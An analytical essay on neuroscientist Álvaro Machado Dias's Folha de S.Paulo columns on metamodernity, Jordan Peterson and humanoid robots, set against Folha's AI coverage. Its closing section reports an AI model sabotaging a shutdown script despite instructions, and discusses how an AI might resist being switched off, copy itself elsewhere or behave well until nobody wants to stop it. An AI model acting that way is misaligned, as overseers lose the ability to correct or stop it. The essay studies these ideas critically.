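# Álvaro Machado Dias's Folha de S.Paulo column on AI and the future

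## The columnist, the newspaper and its readers

Álvaro Machado Dias is a Brazilian neuroscientist at the Federal University of São Paulo (Unifesp) who has written a column on technology, the brain and social change for *Folha de S.Paulo*, a national daily. Three of his columns are available in full outside the newspaper. In *Metamodernidade está nos permitindo vencer o ceticismo* (2023), Dias says that a new cultural period has followed postmodernism, the late twentieth-century outlook that distrusts universal theories and claims to truth. A December 2023 column is about humanoid robots, and *Peterson virou guru da ultradireita* (2024) is about Jordan Peterson, the Canadian psychologist and self-help author.

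Dias's column on metamodernity doesn't mention artificial intelligence (AI), and his column on Peterson gives it half a sentence. Readers who come to him for AI can therefore expect broader writing about how societies change, with AI as one of the changes.

### Research and academic rank

Dias studies decision-making. Museu do Amanhã's *Álvaro Machado Dias*, an undated biography from the science museum in Rio de Janeiro, lists his fields as neuroeconomics (brain research applied to economic choices), economic psychology, AI, blockchain and the future of work, among others. He directs a Centre for Advanced Studies in Decision-Making. At LiNC, a clinical neuroscience laboratory in Unifesp's medical school, he coordinates research on decisions and on neuromodulation, the deliberate altering of brain activity. According to the Portuguese text, he also teaches in the university's business school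 and in psychiatry. The English translation beside it instead lists degrees from the business school, apparently by mistake.

Some of his work has been outside laboratory research. FAPESP's *Alvaro Machado Dias*, a record that the São Paulo state research foundation takes from his CV in the national Lattes database, lists two completed research grants, one completed scholarship and two art installations. One installation, at the Inhotim art park in 2013, involved "social EEG" (EEG is the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp). The other, Encephalon, was in the Museu do Amanhã. He was also lead scientist of a blockchain project, Rhizom. Because the record is based on his CV, its superlatives, such as "world's biggest neuroscience installation", are best read as his own claims.

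English biographies differ on his rank. Museu do Amanhã calls him "Associate Professor" and FAPESP calls him "Full professor". The discrepancy comes from the Brazilian title *livre-docente*, which has no English equivalent. A university grants it, above the doctorate, to a candidate who passes a public examination before a panel of professors. The examination usually includes a thesis or an account of the candidate's own work, a test lecture and a written test. The title most resembles the German *Habilitation* and is a qualification rather than a job. The Brazilian equivalent of a full professor is *professor titular*, the highest academic post.

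The museum's Portuguese text gives his title as "Professor Associado Livre-Docente", an associate professor who has passed the *livre-docência* examination. Folha's bylines of July 2023 and September 2024 have only "professor livre-docente". None of these sources uses *titular* (full professor), so "associate professor" is the safer translation. A later promotion could explain the other version, but a loose translation of *livre-docente* seems more likely.

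### Radio and business

Dias is also a columnist on CBN, an all-news radio network owned by Grupo Globo, which also owns Folha's competitor *O Globo*. Rio2C's *Álvaro Machado Dias*, an undated profile from a creative-industries festival in Rio de Janeiro, calls him a "neuroscientist and futurist" and names both the newspaper and the radio network. The same profile appears in Rio2C's *Full Professor* (2024) with an event date of 5 June 2024, so he held both roles until at least then.

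The festival also names three firms in which he is a partner. Instituto Locomotiva is a research company that surveys Brazilian consumers and public opinion. Rio2C gives WeMind's full name as "WeMind Innovation Office", which suggests that it works on innovation for other organisations. Rio2C does not describe MetaHuman's business, and Folha's bylines do not mention the firm.

Dias earns part of his living from changes that he also explains to newspaper readers. Museu do Amanhã lists the future of work and ways of introducing new technology in medicine, pharmaceuticals and companies among his research subjects. Many academics who write for newspapers are in the same position, and Folha prints Locomotiva and WeMind under his name. Neither the metamodernity column nor the Peterson column mentions either firm in its text. The passage closest to his business is in the metamodernity column, where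 he finds the innovation models of Gartner, an American research and advisory company, unsatisfactory as an account of how ideas succeed one another.

### Folha de S.Paulo

The newspaper began on 19 February 1921 as *Folha da Noite*. Its founders, the journalists Olival Costa and Pedro Cunha, wanted to oppose *O Estado de S. Paulo*, the more conservative paper of the rural elites. A morning edition followed in 1925 and an afternoon one in 1949, and the paper has been called *Folha de S. Paulo* since 1960. It went online in 1995 and added a paywall in the 2010s. This history comes from *Inteligência Artificial Generativa (IAG)* (Ribeiro, 2024), an undergraduate journalism thesis at the Federal University of Juiz de Fora. The thesis is also the best source on what Folha's readers were learning about AI shortly before the metamodernity column came out.

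Ribeiro reports that Folha's paid circulation averaged 797,000 a day in 2023, almost twice the 400,700 of *O Globo*. He takes the figures from Folha's own report of data from the Instituto Verificador de Comunicação, which audits Brazilian media. Digital subscriptions made up 755,500 of Folha's total, leaving about 41,500 printed copies. A Folha columnist therefore writes for the largest paying newspaper audience in Brazil, nearly all of it on screens. Circulation does not measure how many of those subscribers open any one column.

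Folha describes itself in its editorial principles as a "public square" where opposing views meet. In 2024 it added a section on AI. Its journalists may use AI tools in their work, from planning a story to presenting it, but they stay responsible for the result, and a person must review anything meant for publication.

### What else readers learned about generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to a request. Developers train a text system on huge amounts of human writing until it can predict which word is likely to come next, and the system builds its answers from these predictions. This method allows it to produce fluent essays on demand, but also false statements that are just as fluent. The American company OpenAI released the best-known example, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022.

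Folha's first article in Ribeiro's collection came nineteen days later. It was a *Financial Times* piece about students who might use ChatGPT to cheat. Ribeiro searched the websites of Folha and *O Globo* for articles published from that point to the end of June 2023 and got 113 results at Folha and 604 at *O Globo*. Removing repeats, passing mentions, newsletters, blogs and opinion articles left 76 items from Folha and 72 from *O Globo*.

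| | Folha | O Globo |
|---|---|---|
| News items in the sample | 76 | 72 |
| Written wholly by the newspaper | 52.6% | 26.4% |
| Longer reports, as against short news | 57.9% | 45.8% |
| Largest section | Technology, 69.7% | Economy, 90.3% |
| Critical in tone, of 25 read closely | 14 | 16 |

The rest of Folha's items came from foreign outlets such as the *Financial Times*, the BBC and *The New York Times*. Bloomberg alone supplied 37.5% of *O Globo*'s items. A good part of both newspapers' coverage of generative AI in its first months was therefore translated foreign news.

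Ribeiro concludes that Folha was more critical, with more attention to biased systems, misinformation and the lack of regulation, while *O Globo* focused more on markets and competition. The difference in subject matter is believable, since Folha's reporters wrote about risks to journalists and creative workers, and *O Globo* had more on start-ups and corporate uses. The evidence for a difference in tone is much weaker. By Ribeiro's own count, 16 of *O Globo*'s 25 pieces were critical, compared with 14 of Folha's 25, and Ribeiro acknowledges this a page after calling Folha more critical.

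The study's design may also account for some of the contrast between the two papers, because it compared different desks. For the close reading, Ribeiro kept only Folha's technology pages (53 items) and *O Globo*'s economy pages (65 items), and picked articles from these by their most frequent words. In any newspaper, a technology desk will write more about how a system fails, and an economy desk more about who profits.

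The remaining evidence gives a fair picture of Folha's technology pages in early 2023. A few American companies dominated them. "Google" occurs 158 times across the 53 articles, "OpenAI" 115 times and "Microsoft" 84. Typical stories were about Microsoft investing billions in OpenAI, or the publisher of the British *Daily Mirror* considering ChatGPT for routine local news.

*Cobertura jornalística sobre Inteligência Artificial* (Essenfelder and Ranieri, 2026) is a newer and harsher assessment, based on 104 news stories from the same two newspapers. Essenfelder and Ranieri found the coverage superficial, with little diversity of opinion and little to encourage debate. This is in tension with Ribeiro's picture of a critical Folha, but both can be right, since an article can warn about bias or lost jobs and still quote the same few people.

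Folha's readers had also long been used to neuroscientific explanations of social matters, so a neuroscientist who writes about society there is working in a familiar genre. In *A neurociência na Folha de S. Paulo*, Dos-Santos, Gontijo and colleagues sorted the newspaper's neuroscience news from 1986 to 2015 into twelve themes. In nine of them, the coverage explained social matters by biology, turned people into chronic patients, or both.

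None of this research covers Dias's column. Ribeiro deliberately left out opinion articles, and Essenfelder and Ranieri worked with news. If Folha's news pages were short of argument about AI, its columnists could have supplied some, but neither study examined whether they did. Dias may not have been doing so at the time. Three days after Ribeiro's last Folha item, dated 29 June 2023, he published a long essay on the spirit of the time that did not discuss AI.

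### The column's dates and its reception

That essay, published on 2 July 2023, is the earliest of the three columns. Dias ends it by telling readers not to miss the column's next articles, so the column was running, or at least planned as a series, by mid-2023. Its starting date is unknown. The Peterson column of 22 September 2024 is the latest of the three. Both dates were Sundays, which suggests a weekend slot, but three columns in almost fifteen months are too few to show whether it ran weekly or monthly. No dated evidence confirms that the column still runs in 2026, and nothing indicates that Folha or Dias ended it.

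Luiz Carlos Bresser-Pereira, an economist and former finance minister, reproduces other writers' press articles on his website, where the three columns can be read outside the paywall. The reprints are evidence that somebody thought the columns worth keeping, but poor evidence of popularity. Dias has no special place on the site, which also reproduces pieces on AI by other Folha writers. One of these, *'Hype da IA' não pode rebaixar o pensamento humano* (Roque, 2026), is a historical essay against the idea that the technology's course is fixed. Another, *Muitos times para um coração* (Castro, 2026), is a humorous column about asking an AI which football club a dead comedian supported and getting an answer that depended on how the question was worded.

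The site is also a skewed sample. Bresser-Pereira is interested in politics and social theory, so he might well keep a column on the far right and pass over one on, say, brain implants. Two of the three surviving columns are about ideas and politics, but that proportion may not hold for Dias's whole output.

Dias makes one claim of influence himself, writing in the metamodernity column that the article introduces the concept to Brazil. That claim could be checked against earlier Brazilian writing on the subject, but being first would not show that readers took up the idea. Page-view counts from Folha would be direct evidence of what they read, while letters, published replies and citations would be weaker substitutes. Without any of these, Dias's most-read columns cannot be identified.

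## How the column explains social change

Dias sets out a general theory of social change in his July 2023 column on metamodernity. In the Peterson column, fourteen months later, he offers a narrower theory of how self-help turns into moral thought. Both columns go through many ideas quickly, and their arguments are weakest in the links between one step and the next.

### Trends, synapses and a "brain"

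Dias opens the metamodernity column with a practical question about how to tell when a passing trend is about to become dominant. He first gives an answer he attributes to researchers at Gartner. A trend spreads within a niche until influential people who are good at explaining new ideas to the public take it up. Many others then adopt it, mostly without practising it or thinking about it critically. It survives if it meets a practical or existential need and people keep working to improve and spread it.

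In Dias's view, the "synapses" a trend forms with the other important changes of its period decide its fate. A synapse is a junction between nerve cells, but here it means a link between ideas. Sometimes these links form a "brain" that works independently of the ideas behind it. This brain, which Dias calls the spirit of the time, determines what most people find acceptable, what they want to be and own, and what they consider good taste. Ideas create this spirit, which then determines how well later ideas do. When the expectations of a period fail, its spirit weakens and trends that looked popular lose their appeal.

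The two-way influence is the best part of the theory. It allows for something that the Gartner account, as he tells it, leaves out: the same idea could fail in one decade and succeed in another because its neighbours had changed. (Gartner probably never meant to explain why one worldview replaces another.)

Dias's brain comparison mostly describes social change rather than explaining it. His argument would be the same if he wrote "connection" instead of "synapse" and "climate of opinion" instead of "brain". He doesn't say what counts as a synapse between two ideas, how anyone would measure its strength, or how many it takes to make a brain. In neuroscience, connections between nerve cells that are active together tend to strengthen, and unused ones tend to weaken, so he could have asked which ideas people met together, in the same courses, newspapers or political movements.

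As it stands, the theory can't predict which trends will last. Dias's explanation is that a trend lasts if it becomes part of the spirit of the time, but the main sign that this has happened is that the trend lasted. A test would require listing a young trend's links before anyone knew the outcome and comparing them with its rivals' links. ChatGPT, then seven months old, would have been an obvious candidate. Dias admits that in the largest transitions the signal is hard to separate from the noise, and that few people manage to describe them early. He also says that a new spirit of the time passes through stages analogous to those of an emerging trend, only at a different speed, so he applies on a larger scale the stages he found unsatisfactory for trends.

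### From modernity to postmodernism

Dias uses history to illustrate the theory, beginning with 1910–1930, when psychoanalysis, relativity and quantum mechanics all became famous. The same years brought the First World War, the end of the great empires, a pandemic, penicillin and radio. He adds the aeroplane, though the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont had already flown in Paris in 1906. Dias sees a belief in unifying principles and final theories as the link between these developments. Examples of such theories are relativity in physics and Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* in philosophy.

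The Second World War broke that confidence. Hitler had presented his racism as science, and totalitarian programmes of every kind had looked rational, so people stopped trusting grand accounts of human progress. Scholars began to expose who stands behind supposed truths about human nature. Dias calls the war's lesson an "excitatory synapse" for this work.

His next example, from his own field, fits badly. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published axioms for rational choice, and from the 1950s Maurice Allais and others showed that people's real choices depend on context. Dias treats this as part of the same turn against universal reason. But Allais challenged a theory by finding choices that contradicted it, which is ordinary science. The later research on "heuristics and biases" kept the axioms as its standard, because a choice is only biased by comparison with a correct one.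 Dias has counted a resemblance between two intellectual movements as a link, which is easy to do with a concept as loose as his synapse.

Dias says postmodernism began to emerge in the 1940s and got its name in the 1970s. He calls rejection its "neurotransmitter", irony its characteristic style and "discourse" its key word. His examples run from Andy Warhol's pop art to Frank Gehry's Walt Disney Concert Hall in Los Angeles, but his main target is Jean-François Lyotard, the French philosopher who in 1979 described a general loss of faith in "metanarratives", the big stories societies use to justify themselves. According to Dias, Lyotard put verbal constructions above every other aspect of reality. But in the passage Dias quotes as support, Lyotard makes a more careful claim, and only about society. He calls language games the minimum relation a society needs in order to exist, and expressly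 leaves open whether all social relations are of this kind.

Faria (2022), in *Educação, emancipação e pós-modernidade*, disputes this reading of the period. Faria argues that speaking of a postmodern condition means admitting that modern tools cannot solve certain problems, not declaring that everything is narrative. Cicero (2010) had objected to the sequence of eras itself in Folha, thirteen years before the column. *As ilusões pós-modernistas* called the supposed overcoming of the modern age an illusion, and postmodernism a dated, eclectic tendency. If Cicero is right, there was no postmodern era for metamodernity to follow.

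### Credit and blame

Dias criticises postmodernism but also credits it with putting "Western" and "peripheral" thinkers on an equal footing and with taking apart the racist accounts of the tropics that Europeans had built on travellers' tales. He writes that it has "surely" improved the lives of women, black and mixed-race people, Indigenous people and LGBTQIA+ people. This praise is generous, and as loosely argued as his criticism, because many of those gains came through appeals to equal rights for everyone, one of the most universal principles modernity produced.

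Dias counts an art industry that serves gallery owners and other businesspeople among the negatives. One of his two examples is Damien Hirst's shark in formaldehyde, which he says the artist bought for £50,000 and sold for $8 million. The buyer and later seller was actually the collector Charles Saatchi. He commissioned the work from Hirst in 1991 for £50,000, according to *Damien Hirst in talks to replace rotting shark* (Ruiz and Harris, 2006), and sold it in late 2004 to Steve Cohen, an American hedge fund manager, through the dealer Larry Gagosian. The sale price is uncertain. Saatchi's side gave it as $12 million (£6.5 million), but some traders doubted that figure, according to The Art Newspaper's *Rumoured sale of Damien Hirst's formaldehyde tiger shark*. The column's figure of $8 million also circulated widely, as DailyArt Magazine's *5 Paintings of Satan You Haven’t Seen Before* notes.

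The slip doesn't weaken Dias's argument, and the true story would have supported it better. A collector paid for the work, a dealer arranged the sale and a financier bought it, which is the tie between art and business that Dias complains about. The slip does suggest that he was writing from memory, and that readers should check his other details before repeating them.

### Lyotard and the vaccines

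Dias's most serious charge is that the postmodern attack on Western reason turned into distrust of science as a tool of the powerful. He says this helps to explain why it was so easy during the pandemic to convince unwary people that vaccines could be instruments of control. A few lines later he makes a bolder claim, tracing the habit of giving an Instagram post the same weight as a newspaper editorial to a practice that "emanates" from Lyotard's words.

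He offers no evidence for the link to vaccines. He cites no survey of people who refused them and doesn't explain how a French philosopher's ideas might have reached those people. If the link were real, people who distrust vaccines should be more inclined than others to think that truth depends on who is speaking, and they should have picked this up somewhere that postmodern ideas had reached, such as a university.

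There are reasons to doubt that postmodernism explains resistance to vaccines. Someone who believes that vaccines are a secret means of control believes in a single hidden truth that explains a great deal, which looks more like a metanarrative than like Lyotard's suspicion of metanarratives. Resistance to vaccines is also much older than postmodernism. Rio de Janeiro had a revolt against compulsory smallpox vaccination in 1904, seventy-five years before Lyotard's book. Academic relativism may still have left some educated people with less to say against the rumours, but Dias doesn't make this weaker claim.

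The same goes for his passage on Jair Bolsonaro, the far-right former president. Dias says that Bolsonaro and his "blood-related" marketers (his sons) sorted people into WhatsApp groups by what they rejected, as the American strategist Steve Bannon had taught. This may well describe the campaign, but politicians in every period have rallied people against common enemies, so postmodernism isn't needed to explain it.

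### A borrowed name for the new period

By 2023, Dias writes, people were tired of irony, deliberately obscure theory, and the notion that homeopathy and surgery are parallel "discourses" on cancer. He sees a new spirit forming that keeps postmodernism's respect for minorities but drops rejection as an end in itself. The signs he cites are more sincere art, a surge of writing about the future, and the arrival of climate catastrophe on the global agenda. He gives no figures for any of them. He credits two cultural theorists, Timotheus Vermeulen and Robin van den Akker, with the new spirit's name and the phrase "pragmatic idealism."

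Vermeulen and van den Akker's own version is stranger and more cautious. *Notes on metamodernism* (2010) describes a "structure of feeling", a sensibility widespread in a culture, that swings between modern enthusiasm and postmodern irony. They picture it as a pendulum swinging among many poles and warn against thinking of it as a balance. When enthusiasm nears fanaticism, the pendulum swings back towards irony, and when irony nears apathy, it swings back towards enthusiasm. People with this sensibility act as if history had a goal, though they don't believe it has one. Vermeulen and van den Akker compare them to a donkey that never catches the carrot it is chasing but, because it keeps walking, reaches places it would otherwise never have seen.

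So scepticism remains part of the original idea, whereas Dias says metamodernity defeats it. He also wants society to test competing ideas against evidence and adopt the best, which is closer to the modern confidence he says is over. He announces an "Era", whereas Vermeulen and van den Akker offered linked observations, mostly about art, architecture and film, as an invitation to debate. They called their approach "essayistic rather than scientific" and "rhizomatic", a word Dias uses to characterise postmodernism.

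The two accounts agree that climate change plays a large part in the shift, and both use Hirst as an example of what is passing. The 2010 essay also describes Saatchi, whom Dias leaves out of his shark story, as having long personified postmodern art.

The column does not mention metamodernism's competitors. Vermeulen and van den Akker discuss several, including Gilles Lipovetsky's "hypermodern", Alan Kirby's "digimodernism" and Robert Samuels's "automodernism", and observe that most such proposals are built around technology. A technology columnist might have been expected to consider one of them. Dias also does not mention metamodernism's critics. Eve (2018), in *some critiques of metamodernism*, returned to objections from a 2012 article, and *Meta Modernity & The End of Postmodernity?* raises the suspicion that metamodernism merely rebrands postmodernism.

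His claim to have introduced the concept in Brazil is wrong. *Arte & Ensaios*, a journal of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, had published a Portuguese translation of the essay in December 2017, five and a half years earlier. *Notas sobre o metamodernismo* (Vermeulen and van den Akker, 2017) already contains "idealismo pragmático", the phrase Dias quotes. He may have been the first to explain the idea to a newspaper's general readership, but that is harder to check. The idea was no longer new abroad either, since the theorists' webzine, Notes on Metamodernism, had run from 2009 to 2016.

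Dias promised follow-up articles on how metamodernity was appearing and how it would affect the main areas of life. None seems to be available outside Folha's paywall, though they may exist behind it, or he may have dropped the plan. Without them, the theory lacks the part that would have made it testable, its application to particular areas of life over the next few years. The Peterson column doesn't use the term "metamodernity."

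### Self-help as a transitional mediator

Jordan Peterson was a well-cited personality psychologist at the University of Toronto before he became famous in 2016 for opposing a Canadian bill against discrimination over gender expression. His book *12 Rules for Life* followed in 2018. Dias wants to explain how a man whose best-known advice is to tidy your room became an authority for the far right. (Peterson rejects the label and calls himself a "traditionalist liberal", as IHU (2024), the site of an institute at a Brazilian Jesuit university, reports.)

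Dias explains social change through the "transitional mediator", something that carries a person or a society from one state to another and then loses its importance. He treats self-help as psychology without an analyst, which people lean on like a walking stick until they reach a firmer footing and then put away. He says this is why successful people don't read self-help and prefer "soft Buddhism" and similar techniques. He cites nothing for this, and one could easily call soft Buddhism a kind of self-help.

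He applies the idea first to Peterson's followers, whom he describes as shy young men with weak fathers who feel that nobody notices them. Peterson plays the stern father and turns their anguish into an urge to defeat an opponent. As they become comfortable expressing aggression, they need his rules less, much as soldiers need less training once killing feels normal. Peterson has moved in the same direction, from personal advice to campaigns against "woke" ideology and climate science.

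As evidence that these young men are in trouble, Dias mentions that the share of young British men neither working nor studying was at a ten-year high, and that over 60% of them were not looking for a job. He also mentions a British study based on 48 surveys in which people rated young white men worst on all five negative traits. These figures suggest that Peterson has an audience, but they don't show that his readers start with self-help and end up angrier.

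Sharpe (2024) explains this popularity differently in *After Trickle Down, Kicking Down*, arguing that Peterson appeals to the far right, among others, because he presents inequality as natural and eternal. Following a group of readers for several years could help separate the two explanations. Readers should lose interest in the rules as their confidence grows if Dias is right, but stay interested because they believe in natural hierarchy if Sharpe is right.

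Dias claims that self-help does for society what it does for the individual, and that it is the transitional element in twenty-first-century moral thought. He says that moral philosophy is increasingly self-help extended beyond the self, and that its two central models, the prisoner's dilemma and the trolley problem, appear in the best-reviewed self-help bestsellers.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but if both do, they end up worse off than if neither had. Dias takes from it the strategy of tit for tat, which is to begin generously and then copy the other player's last move. He thinks this principle is very good, and it is when the players expect to meet again, but it offers no protection in a single encounter. The trolley problem asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Dias draws from it the maxim that personal feelings can get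 in the way of social progress. He is warier of this maxim because it easily leads to questionable policies, such as "nudges" that steer people's choices and handing hard decisions to AI.

Both models came from academic work, one from game theory and the other from moral philosophy, and popular authors picked them up later. This is a difficulty for a theory in which self-help forms the moral thought. A bigger difficulty is that a transitional mediator has to fade. If moral philosophy is turning into self-help on a larger scale, self-help is prevailing, and Dias never describes a society that could do without it.

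### Weber, and the essay that Dias does not name

Dias says his reasoning is not new and finds it in Max Weber, the German sociologist who linked Protestantism to the rise of modern capitalism. He writes that Weber essentially treats religion as a transitional mediator. This is much closer to what the American critic Fredric Jameson wrote about Weber in a 1973 essay on the "vanishing mediator" than to what Weber himself wrote. The column doesn't mention Jameson. Dias may have come across the idea second-hand, since Slavoj Žižek and others have used it widely, or arrived at it himself.

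Jameson (2017), in *The vanishing mediator*, a reprint of the essay, sorts Weber's material into ends and means, that is, what people live for and how they organise their lives. Critical Legal Thinking's *Frederic Jameson* (2020) sets out the four stages that result:

1. In the Middle Ages, monks lead disciplined, methodical lives for the sake of heaven, while everyone outside the monastery lives by tradition.
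2. Luther attacks the separate life of the monastery. One might expect daily life to become more secular at once.
3. Calvin makes ordinary life a trial for salvation instead, so that every Christian has to live with a monk's discipline. The whole world becomes a monastery.
4. Once people have learned to work methodically, the economy no longer needs the religious purpose, and it falls away.

The explanation comes in the third stage, where religion prepares the way for a secular economy by first becoming stronger in everyday life. Jameson sees the same pattern in the French Revolution, whose radicals championed equality until the middle class had won and a market society could take over. Critical Legal Thinking criticizes this part of the essay as far too quick.

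Dias describes society before and after the change, but not a third stage. His account of the young men comes closer to including one. Peterson offers them an old vocabulary of fathers, myths and order, and they use it to become something their fathers were not. If Dias had developed this idea, he would have explained how social change happens as well as naming it.

Machado Dias qualifies the parallel by noting that Weber's thesis is controversial, because religion shows no sign of disappearing and its recent decline in the West has causes other than capitalism. This caveat only partly applies to Jameson's version, in which the religious reason for disciplined work has to disappear. That can happen even if church attendance stays high.

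### The manner of the two columns

Both columns use the vocabulary of the brain. The 2023 column's theory depends on it, but in the Peterson column it is reduced to jokes. Dias tells readers to save the key point "in the hippocampus", a part of the brain important for memory, and calls Peterson "an Olavo de Carvalho with neurons".

That second joke depends on a Brazilian reader's knowledge of Carvalho. *Uma obra entre o reacionarismo e o conservadorismo* (Chaloub, 2022) describes him as the most influential intellectual of the country's far right in the decade to 2022. He taught philosophy online and had a YouTube programme, and Bolsonaro had one of Carvalho's books on the table during his first televised speech as president-elect, as Amado recounts in *Gramscismo e globalismo*. The comparison gives readers a quick idea of a Canadian they may never have read, and it also insults Carvalho.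 Machado Dias uses Bolsonaro in a similar way in the earlier column, to connect French philosophy to something readers had on their phones.

Dias grants that postmodernism did some good and that Peterson is highly intelligent, and he says when he is giving an opinion. He complains that irony in newspaper columns is a postmodern habit of preferring contempt to informed description, but uses it himself in the same piece when he calls tuberculosis "this social construction of the lung".

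The 2023 column's citations are unusually detailed for a newspaper, with authors, years and even page numbers for Lyotard and for a 1989 text on critical teaching. Its source for the end of ideology, "Bell, 2000", is a reissue of a 1960 book. The Peterson column gives neither title nor authors for the study of 48 surveys. The copy on Bresser-Pereira's site also has "tic for tac" and "Richard Taller" for the economist Richard Thaler, which may be copying errors. In both columns, the references are mostly to what thinkers wrote. The 2023 column cites page 11 of Lyotard, but gives no source for its claim that such writing made Brazilians afraid of a vaccine.

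## What the column says about AI, robots, work and the brain

Dias's column of 17 December 2023, *Produção em massa de robôs humanoides aponta inflexão tecnológica* ("Mass production of humanoid robots points to a technological turning point"), opens with the popular fear that a future version of GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, will subjugate humanity. Dias objects that someone can unplug the server, and that a machine can learn some things about the world only by being there.

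Both objections depend on the machine having no body. A language model runs on computers that people own and power, and it learns about the world mostly from material that people recorded. A robot that walks around on its own battery would be harder to unplug, and it could learn about its surroundings directly. This connects the column's opening on chatbots to its subject, humanoid robots. If the objections are right, AI with a body is the development to watch.

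### Pulling the plug

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard reply to the first objection in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, unless its designers took special care. It would resist because staying on helps it win games, as it would help with almost any other goal, and not because it has a survival instinct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point in *Human Compatible* (2019) when he writes that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

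The reply applies only to a system that pursues a goal over some time, knows that people can stop it and has some means of preventing them. A chatbot that answers a question and waits for the next one, the kind of AI most of Dias's readers knew in 2023, hardly meets these conditions. But he was writing about a future GPT, and any system capable of subjugating humanity would presumably anticipate that people might turn it off. It could copy itself to other computers, or behave well until nobody wanted to turn it off.

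Some experimental evidence supports the reply. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. A script is much easier to disable than a power supply, so the result does not refute Dias's objection if it is taken literally, but it does count against the assumption that a machine will let people stop it.

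Russell has also studied when a machine would let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues modelled a robot that is unsure of an action's value to its owner, U, which could be positive or negative. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average over the robot's guesses, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits for an owner who knows U and will stop a bad action, the expected value is E[max(U, 0)], which is never lower than the other two. For example, if the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 4 and waiting is worth 7. Waiting has no advantage if the robot is certain about U, and it can be worse if the owner often makes mistakes. So a machine might leave its off switch alone, but only if someone designs it to.

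People may also fail to unplug a server in time, because someone has to notice the problem, have the authority to act and accept the disruption. A company may run one model on thousands of machines, with hospitals and banks depending on it. Dias is right that AI needs electricity and that people control the supply, so cutting the power is a useful safeguard, but it isn't enough to dismiss the fear.

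People can still shut down an AI that has a body. A humanoid robot soon stops if nobody recharges it, and if its software runs in a data centre, someone can unplug the server.

### A machine that learns by watching

The column's subheading mentions cultural transmission in machines, in which skills and knowledge pass from one individual to another through imitation and teaching. It probably refers to *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), which researchers at Google DeepMind published nineteen days before the column. The subject and date fit well, but nothing firmer confirms the link. A preprint of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, had appeared in March 2022.

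The "agent" in this study is a neural network that controls a figure in a simulated world, a square of bumpy ground between 16 and 37 metres across, often with obstacles. The agent gains a point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses one for each mistake. The order changes each episode, and the agent is not given it. Two orders are correct, one the reverse of the other, so the chance of guessing right with n spheres is 2/(n−1)!, or one in three for four spheres, one in twelve for five and one in sixty for six. A second figure, the expert, is given the order, and the agent can find it either by experimenting or by watching the expert.

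Bhoopchand and colleagues trained the agent by trial and error, rewarding it for entering spheres and never for copying the expert. They gave it a memory and an extra exercise in predicting the expert's position, so that it would pay attention to the expert. They also made the expert disappear at random, which forced the agent to remember what it had seen, and gradually made the worlds harder. In a simple version of the task, an agent without the memory, the expert or the attention exercise scored nothing. Without an expert, it learned to avoid the spheres altogether, and so lost no points.

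To measure how much the agent learned from the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues used the formula

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's score, and the three A's are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, absent throughout, and present for only the first half of the episode. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0. One that follows perfectly but remembers nothing gets 0.75, because it matches the expert for the whole episode in the first term and for half the episode in the second. An agent that carries on perfectly after the expert leaves gets close to 1.

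During training in a small, empty world, the agent first wandered, then learned to follow the expert, and then learned to remember. Its CT score eventually fell back towards 0 because it had learned to find the order by experiment and no longer needed the expert. The agent also overtook the expert, a simple program that always went to the centre of a sphere when touching it would have been enough.

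The evidence that the agent copied the expert is strong. In 1,000 trials, the expert demonstrated one of the two correct orders, and in every completed round the agent went in the direction it had seen. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, the agent also copied it and kept following it after the expert had left, which the researchers describe as a safety problem.

This only partly supports Dias. The order of the spheres existed only within an episode, so the agent couldn't have learned it from older data, and it did learn something on the spot. But it did so in a simulation, without a physical body. The simulation also left out much of what makes robotics difficult. The agent needed no fine control of its movements, could always see its goals and couldn't do anything irreversible, such as breaking a glass. The researchers give a qualified "no" when they consider whether their method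 would work more generally. They hope for a kitchen robot that could adapt when somebody moves the spoons, but their only human demonstrator was a member of their own team.

"Culture" is also too strong a word for learning a route between spheres. The agent learned the route from a demonstrator and passed nothing on to others. Bhoopchand and colleagues say that cultural evolution, in which skills build up over generations, requires this kind of transmission from demonstrator to learner but may require more.

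Dias's second objection is strongest for manual skill, since nobody learns how firmly to hold an egg by reading about it. It is weaker for facts, because a program without a body can ask people on the scene or look through their cameras. It is weakest where the fear of a takeover is most serious, because people exercise much of their power over money, communications and computers through screens, and a machine doesn't need hands to do the same.

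### Mass production so far

Six weeks before the column, China's industry ministry published guidelines that called for mass production of humanoid robots by 2025. Dias may have had the guidelines in mind, though several Western companies were also announcing factories at the time.

The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, more than 5,000 of them from the Chinese company AgiBot. Most makers had only a handful of prototypes in 2023, but the total is still small for an industrial product. Factories installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, or roughly forty for every humanoid shipped in 2025. Full-year figures for 2026 don't exist yet, so the latest evidence is about what the robots can do and what limits production.

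Humanoid robots have improved quickly. SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan, describes a dozen humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree performing kung fu on China's televised New Year gala on 17 February 2026. They did backflips and had to recover from errors as they went. A year earlier, Unitree's robots had performed a much simpler routine on the same programme. However, a rehearsed show on a prepared stage is a poor test of the on-the-spot learning that Dias was writing about.

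Commercial use is further behind. McKinsey's undated article *Humanoid robots* calls the gap between pilot projects and what is viable at scale "wide". Transport Journal, a trade publication, gives some of the reasons. Batteries hold too little energy and the machines have trouble getting rid of heat, so they can work only for limited periods. The industry also needs large numbers of high-precision screws, bearings and actuators (the parts that move the joints), and its supply chains aren't yet ready for mass production. If costs keep falling, Transport Journal expects humanoids to start with simple jobs such as picking items and handling parcels.

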